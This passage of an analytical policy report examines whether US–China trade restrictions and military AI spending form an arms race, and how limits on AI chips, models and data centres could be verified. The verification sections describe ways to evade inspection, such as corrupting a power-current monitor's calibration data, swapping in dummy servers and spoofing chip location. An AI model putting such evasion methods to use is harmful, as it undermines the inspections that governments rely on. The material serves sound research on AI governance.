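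A high rate of following is weak evidence of reaction, because when subsidies are common, many will follow another by chance. Suppose governments choose products at random, and a typical product attracts an average of m foreign subsidies a year. The chance that at least one of them came in the 12 months before a given subsidy is

1 − e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718. An m of 0.7 gives 50 per cent, the middle of the range for 2009 to 2016. If m then grows in line with the total number of measures, from 0.7 to about 1.2, the chance rises to 70 per cent. The rate of following would have risen about as much as it did even if no government had reacted to another. Governments' growing interest in the same strategic products would push it higher still.

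Shared shocks can produce the same pattern. Jakubik and colleagues count at least 305 measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East during its first two months. They date the recent acceleration to the start of the pandemic and note that many pandemic measures stayed in place after the emergency passed.

The dates on which laws take effect can also mislead about who followed whom. The European Chips Act took effect in September 2023, after the American CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022, but the European Commission had proposed its act six months before the American one passed. The US Congress had in turn approved an earlier version, without funding, in January 2021. Officials on both sides were watching each other while dealing with the same worldwide chip shortage.

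A stronger test would be whether a government becomes more likely to subsidise a product after a rival does so for purely domestic reasons, such as an election promise. That would largely rule out a shared shock as the cause of both subsidies.

There is better evidence that subsidies provoke tariffs. In research on Chinese industrial policy that the economics blog Naked Capitalism (2025) published, raising a subsidy by one percentage point raised foreign anti-dumping and anti-subsidy tariffs by two percentage points. These tariffs are a reaction to the subsidies, but trade law provides for that reaction, since an anti-subsidy tariff is meant to offset a foreign subsidy. The finding is therefore little help in judging whether a chip ban makes a rival arm.

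Export restrictions also last longer than they used to. About half of those introduced before 2020 were still in force a year later, according to Martín Espejo. For restrictions introduced in 2023 and 2024, the share was above 80 per cent in China and the United States and close to 100 per cent in the EU. Even a restriction that a government introduces in anger may therefore remain for years.

### Chips and minerals

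The United States and China have exchanged restrictions for four years, and the dates show more detail than the totals. China's main leverage is its control of minerals. It produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which is used in some advanced chips, and dominates rare-earth processing.

| Date | American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment | Complaint to the WTO in December |
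| July 2023 | | Export licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits on the 17th | Export licences for graphite on the 20th |
| August 2024 | | Export limits on antimony |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more equipment on the 2nd | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States on the 3rd |
| February to April 2025 | New tariffs | Controls on tungsten and four other minerals, then on seven rare earths |
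| September to October 2025 | Entity List extended to companies at least half-owned by listed ones on 29 September | Much wider rare-earth controls on 9 October |
| November 2025 | September rule suspended for a year | October controls and the December 2024 ban suspended for a year |
| June 2026 | More companies added to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Dual-use exports to ten American firms banned |
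| August 2026 | Telecoms regulator's restrictions on Chinese companies | Tighter export controls on drones and their parts |
| November 2026 | Rule on rented chips, announced on the 16th | Threat of countermeasures on the 17th, then a longer suspension of the mineral ban on the 24th |

China has clearly been reacting to American measures. Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, find that its mineral controls often came within days of an American action. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China's December 2024 ban, its first outright ban of this kind, as retaliation for chip controls Washington had announced the day before. In June 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said its export ban was a response to the Pentagon's list, according to China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, so it is a good guide to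 the government's stated reasons but not necessarily to its real ones.

China had been preparing some of the controls for a long time. It began requiring exporters to report all rare-earth shipments in November 2023, which the consultancy Trivium China saw as groundwork for restrictions (*China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*). The wide controls of October 2025 came only ten days after the American rule on part-owned companies, which is very little time to draft six detailed announcements.

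A ministry spokesman justified the October controls by citing both the American rule and the risk that buyers would divert the minerals, as the law firm Mayer Brown reports in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The American rule therefore probably explains the timing of the controls better than why China had them ready. Earlier American restrictions may have been one reason China prepared them.

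China also seems to have learned from American methods. Mayer Brown notes that China's October controls resembled American rules that apply to goods made abroad with American technology or parts. The Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* argues that the two countries' export controls reinforce each other in this way.

### Retaliation or fear?

A state in a security dilemma arms out of fear, but a state that retaliates may only want to make its rival withdraw a measure, and can stop once they reach a deal.

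The Chinese controls of early 2025 look more like bargaining. China imposed them in response to American tariffs rather than chip rules, according to ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls*. Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that China first matched the American tariffs exactly. But China sells more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariffs hurt it more, and it added the rare-earth controls to compensate.

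Retaliation also led to a truce. The day after China announced its October 2025 controls, President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and new American export controls (Deccan Herald timeline). Within weeks both governments had agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year, including the American rule that had set off the exchange (Pillsbury). This would not be expected if every restriction led to a harsher one.

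American actions fit a spiral even less well. The United States introduced its main chip controls because it feared what China's armed forces would do with the chips, not because China had restricted exports. The clearest case of Washington answering a Chinese control is Trump's threat in October 2025, which he dropped. American restrictions do provoke Beijing, but Washington seems to react more to China's progress in technology than to its restrictions.

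Both governments have introduced other restrictions during the truce. In August 2026, China tightened its drone controls and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. Its commerce ministry called these measures "overall restrained" and threatened more if Washington continued (China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026)). On 9 November, China extended its waivers for certain minerals and its suspension of measures against some American companies until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026)).

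A week later, Washington announced its rule on rented chips. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi still met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

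On 24 November China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. It kept a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). As of early December, China does not appear to have carried out its threat over rented chips. It may be waiting for the trade talks to finish, and the short extensions let it bring the metals ban back quickly.

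Liao Fan, a scholar at a Chinese state academy quoted in China Daily, thinks retaliation creates a "deterrence mechanism" that will make Washington hesitate. The rented-chip rule suggests any such deterrence is limited. Still, nobody outside the US government knows what other restrictions officials rejected for fear of losing access to rare earths.

Some retaliation also does less harm than it appears to. China had shipped no gallium or germanium to the United States in 2024 even before it banned such sales, according to Fortune (2024). Counting measures can therefore overstate the harm the two countries do each other.

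### Spending on military AI and autonomy

The arms-race argument depends on whether intervention makes states arm, because trade restrictions are not themselves weapons. Military technology is attracting more money. Bego reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised an estimated $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, and a growing share went to new technologies such as AI.

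Bego considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine a major cause of European intervention. The war increased defence budgets and showed how useful cheap commercial technology could be in battle. European governments are therefore reacting to a rival's invasion of a neighbour rather than to its export controls or AI subsidies.

The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget and $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes whole drones and uncrewed ships, and much of their cost has little to do with AI. The 2026 request was the first to list autonomy separately, so there is no earlier figure for it.

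Officials have sometimes said they were reacting to China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said it would help to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, so it was a response more to China's conventional forces than to its AI.

Evidence on the Chinese side is similar. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania found that American military plans had influenced how Chinese officers thought about AI. Chinese interest in military AI was therefore partly due to the United States well before the chip controls.

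Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the United States. Its researchers found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 public purchasing records from 2020. The estimate excludes secret contracts and covers only one year, so it can't be used to determine whether spending later accelerated.

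China's official defence budget grew hardly any faster after the chip controls of October 2022. It rose by 7.1 per cent that year and by 7.2 per cent in each of the next three. But the budget does not show how much goes to AI, and China could have moved money to AI from elsewhere in the armed forces. The official total is also incomplete. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put China's military spending in 2024 at $314 billion, over a third more than the official figure.

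### The spread of cyber commands

Military cyber units have multiplied too. Few countries had one in 2000, but about 60 did by 2018, according to a count by the political scientist Jason Blessing. Max Smeets, in *No Shortcuts* (2022), reports that more than 40 states had a publicly established cyber command and at least a dozen more were planning one. The totals differ partly because a small unit inside an army's signals branch counts as a cyber unit but would hardly count as a command.

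The United States set up its Cyber Command in 2009 and 2010, around the time Stuxnet became public, and many other countries followed. Some probably acted out of fear, while others were following their allies, especially after NATO declared cyberspace a domain of military operations in 2016. Smeets argues that many of these commands have little ability to attack, because skilled staff, tools and infrastructure are hard to build up. The number of commands therefore shows that governments take cyber conflict seriously, but it is a poor measure of how heavily they are arming.

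### Is it an arms race?

The evidence only partly meets the three conditions for an arms race in the strict sense.

| Area | Are both sides doing more? | Is the pace increasing? | Are they responding to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies and trade measures | Yes | A jump in 2020, then little change to 2024 | Partly, but chance and shared shocks could explain much of the pattern |
| US–China export controls | Yes | Unevenly, with suspensions since late 2025 | China often responds to American measures, the United States mainly to Chinese capabilities |
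| Military AI and autonomy | Yes in the United States, probably in China | Unknown | Some programmes name the rival as a reason |
| Cyber forces | Yes | Unknown for actual capability | Partly, though states also copy allies |

The jump in 2020 fits a shared shock better than a spiral, because a spiral should have kept pushing the number of measures up. But the rise may have resumed since. Jakubik and colleagues find that governments introduced 2.5 times as many measures in 2025 as in an average year before the pandemic. Their data cover 75 countries, so the figure is not directly comparable with Martín Espejo's.

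There is good evidence that American restrictions provoke Chinese ones, but much less that they make China arm faster. The restrictions may not have that effect, or China may reveal too little about its military spending for researchers to detect it. To find out, researchers would need yearly figures for Chinese spending on military AI, autonomy and cyber forces from several years before 2022, and American figures that use the same definitions. Public purchasing records could supply some of these figures, but China has made this work harder by restricting foreign access to several commercial and academic databases since 2023.

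Researchers would also need to know when and why officials approved the main programmes. For example, a large Chinese order for autonomous drones in 2023 would have come after the chip controls, but it would not be a response to them if the army had approved it in 2021.

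## Can limits on dual-use technology be checked, and have states kept them?

A government that signs an agreement to limit military AI has to judge from incomplete evidence whether its rival is cheating. It can ask to send inspectors, but the rival may refuse even if it is complying, because inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the severity of this problem depends on the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely to tell military uses from civilian ones. When integration is high, meaning that both the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology widely, a close look exposes more secrets.

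Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by asking whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether producers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long conversion takes. Integration depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheaply others can adopt it. Drones score high on integration. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for banned armed models could learn how many military drones of all kinds the country could build in a war.

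| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states can check limits from a distance, and inspections reveal little else | Warships: inspectors could learn a lot in a shipyard, but intelligence services can recognise a battleship without them |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons: inspectors would need deep access, which would expose too much |

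Limits on a dual-use technology can become easier to check as the technology changes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted inspections and Moscow refused them. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

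Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are still hard to tell apart, but states can accept inspections because these reveal little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any danger to the country's other defences.

### A study of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, from firearms to satellites. Their list covers weapons and weapon-carrying vehicles that states have used since the industrial revolution, and they checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They divided technologies that had changed a lot into separate periods, which produced 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on distinguishability and integration, then used histories and government archives to find out whether states had tried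 to agree on limits and what had stopped them.

In five cases, the technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. This combination has been called the "dead zone". States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and it has no inspections.

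States did much better with technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used. They relied on their own intelligence for eight of these and accepted restricted inspections for seven others. The record was mixed for technologies that were hard to distinguish but had few uses. Treaties covered nuclear and chemical weapons but not early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles.

### What the study can show about cause

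Vaynman and Volpe covered every technology that met their selection rules, so they could not choose only convenient examples. Their best evidence comes from space, where the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In 1967 American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from orbital weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

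But relations between the two countries had also worsened, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted missile defences in space, which a broad ban could have obstructed. Its officials blamed the lack of an agreement on verification, but a government that doesn't want an agreement has a motive to give a technical reason for refusing one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The danger was real, but these opponents assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest.

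A widely used technology is also expensive to give up, so states may reject limits because of the economic cost rather than the secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as semiconductors partly for this reason. States gain little from limiting them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. The same objection applies to motor vehicles, which governments probably had little interest in limiting. Without them, the dead zone contains only four cases. Vaynman and Volpe also knew how the negotiations had ended when they rated the technologies. Their study is good evidence that dual use makes agreements harder, but it cannot show that any particular agreement is impossible.

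### Where AI, data and cyber tools belong

Vaynman and Volpe would rate semiconductors as widely used, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. That seems right for a rule about what AI chips compute, because a data centre looks the same whoever it serves. A rule about how many chips a country owns is easier to check, because few companies make advanced chips, and running thousands of chips together requires a building with a lot of power and cooling. Under that kind of rule, AI chips are more like warships, which are easy to see but sensitive to inspect. Daley also places large computing clusters between the easy and hard cases.

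Trained models belong in the dead zone. A model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and adapt to military work with a little more training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough for inspections. Inspecting the weights could also reveal a company's most valuable secret.

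A project to build superintelligence might be an exception, since Katzke and Futerman expect it to stand out from civilian work. They suggest keeping its training computers away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about the armed forces. This separation would not make the project easier to recognise.

Data sets belong in the dead zone too, because an advertiser and an army can use the same file of phone locations. A few data sets, such as the Zhousidun images of destroyers, have an obvious military purpose. But an inspector would still have to find them, and the search could expose medical records and trade secrets.

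Cyber tools are the hardest to inspect. Some are popular with both attackers and defenders, such as Nmap, a free program that maps a network's weak points. Inspection could also make a secret hacking tool useless, unlike a missile, because anyone who learns which flaw the tool exploits can have that flaw repaired.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Some researchers hope to make AI easier to control by regulating its hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track new chips from the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could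 trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One image classifier recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. The table compares three sizes of hidden site, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. Its last column shows how long each site would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

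| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months |

Satellites would therefore be little help in enforcing such a low limit. A limit a thousand times higher would be much easier to check, because 1,000 chips would need about 80 years to reach it. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

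A country that cheats at small secret sites would probably still want to use its large, monitored ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes automated checks for forbidden new algorithms at known data centres. A country could still develop such algorithms in secret, but would struggle to use them on most of its chips.

Nuclear inspectors have already faced the problem of undeclared sites. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 partly because it relied on routine inspections of particular facilities. The agency later began assessing all available information about a country's nuclear activities.

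Visits to known sites can also mislead inspectors. According to a 2026 American indictment, smugglers set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

A chip could instead help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. The method cannot locate chips that are switched off or in transit, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could reply from somewhere else.

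### Checking what the chips are doing

If two governments allowed a data centre to run existing models but not to train new ones, inspectors would have to detect hidden training. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded how the current varied during permitted work. Software then checked for departures from that pattern. It detected all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

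Earlier methods learned to recognise training from examples. Kimpson reports that two of them were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in normal conditions, but detected as little as 48 and 43 per cent of training that was disguised in ways they had not seen before. The newer method avoids this weakness because it learns only what permitted work looks like, but an operator can corrupt the recording it learns from. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data made one kind of hidden training undetectable, without causing any alarms that might have warned the inspector.

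Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each chip produced false alarms at that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and inspectors could look for patterns across many chips, but the task would still be much harder at full scale.

Inspectors might also check a company's work without seeing its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting devices to every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The devices would give inspectors hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that anyone with the original data can recompute but that do not reveal it. Inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would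 rerun the work and report whether it had followed the rules.

Inspectors would not have to check everything. If an operator has falsified a share p of its records, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The proposed device could make it harder to send out the results of hidden computing, but could not stop the computing itself. Somebody would still have to guard the building against secret radio links. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not built the device.

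Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. Amodo develops verification equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. None of these demonstrations covers a large working data centre whose government is determined to cheat.

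Researchers disagree about how soon that could change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could check rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the most useful ones for treaties are the least developed. Chips that securely measure their own computing could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. Both findings could be right, because governments can fit external sensors to existing data centres before new chips are ready. But AMC Insights (2026) notes that inspection rules for chemical weapons have lasted since 1997 because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

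Daley doubts that better equipment alone would produce an agreement. Software that can detect a forbidden training run may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's wartime computing capacity. A government that fears this will supply less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand closer inspection. Privacy-preserving methods could ease the problem, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

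### How well states have kept their promises

States have often broken limits that nobody could check properly, but they have broken some inspected ones too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, yet the main naval powers scrapped battleships and largely kept to their agreed totals until the mid-1930s. They were less honest about the size of individual ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* entered a British dock at Gibraltar after an accident, and the British found that it was well over its weight limit. Foreign intelligence services could identify a cruiser much more easily than they could determine its weight. Similarly, satellite images can show a data centre but not how many chips it contains.

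Japan left the naval treaties openly, giving notice in 1934 and withdrawing two years later. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because Japan no longer wanted the limits.

Germany had to accept very intrusive inspections after the First World War. Many of its 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe cite Rheinmetall, which produced artillery under cover of railway work. The victors left much of the machine-tool industry intact because Germany needed it to pay reparations. Even a defeated country could therefore exploit dual use, and the United States and China could not impose comparable inspections on each other.

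The Biological Weapons Convention failed much more seriously. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later drafted an agreement to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. Inspections might not have found every laboratory, but they would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide.

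The UN norms for cyberspace, which are voluntary and have no inspectors, have a poor record too. In December 2015, months after government experts including Russia's had agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for that attack, for the NotPetya malware in 2017 and for an attack on the Viasat satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia denies responsibility, and no organisation rules on such accusations. An attack on communications that an army uses, such as Viasat's, may be lawful in wartime, but NotPetya is harder to excuse because it had many civilian victims.

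A narrower promise seems to have worked for a while. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese hacking by 2016, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

In other cases, states had no new limit to break. The need for consensus has prevented a binding rule on autonomous weapons and slowed additions to the Wassenaar lists. The difficulty of verification only partly explains the lack of a rule on autonomous weapons. States also disagree about whether such weapons need new rules at all, and they were divided even over the mild proposals of 2026, which would have required little inspection.

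### Rules without inspectors

A rule may still work without inspectors if states expect their rivals to retaliate. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but provided for no inspections. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, yet none used it on the battlefields of Europe. A country attacked with gas would have recognised it at once and could have retaliated.

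Fear of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate. Italy had used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Retaliation also depends on finding out about the violation. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, arming alone 5 and mutual arming 2. Suppose these are yearly values, and that a cheat's rival discovers the cheating after n years and then arms permanently. The cheat gains 1 a year until then and loses 2 a year afterwards. If a state values each year w times as much as the one before, with w between 0 and 1, cheating does not pay as long as

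wⁿ ≥ 1/3

If the rival discovers the cheating after one year, w need only be 0.33, so even a fairly short-sighted government would keep the agreement. If discovery takes 20 years, roughly as long as the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden, w must be about 0.95. Rules that rely on reciprocity therefore suit visible acts, such as disabling a power grid, much better than secret development. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that states limit how they use AI rather than what they possess, though states could then respond to a violation only after the damage.

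Reputation gives states a weaker incentive to comply. Governments usually deny breaking rules, which suggests they expect exposure to harm them. But the harm is often small. Western sanctions over NotPetya, for example, did not stop Russian cyberattacks.

Shared fear of accidents can work better, because a state that breaks the rules also endangers itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep a safe distance and stop simulating attacks on each other. Serious incidents became less common. The agreement did not need inspectors because each side's crews could see the other's violations for themselves.

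Foreign governments cannot see inside a nuclear command system, so they cannot check a promise to keep people in control of the weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a partly automated system that would let a small crew order a nuclear launch if an attack killed the country's leaders. Soviet planners accepted some risk of an accident because they were more afraid of losing the ability to retaliate. A government with the same fear could give AI a larger part in launch decisions, and its rivals might not find out until a crisis.
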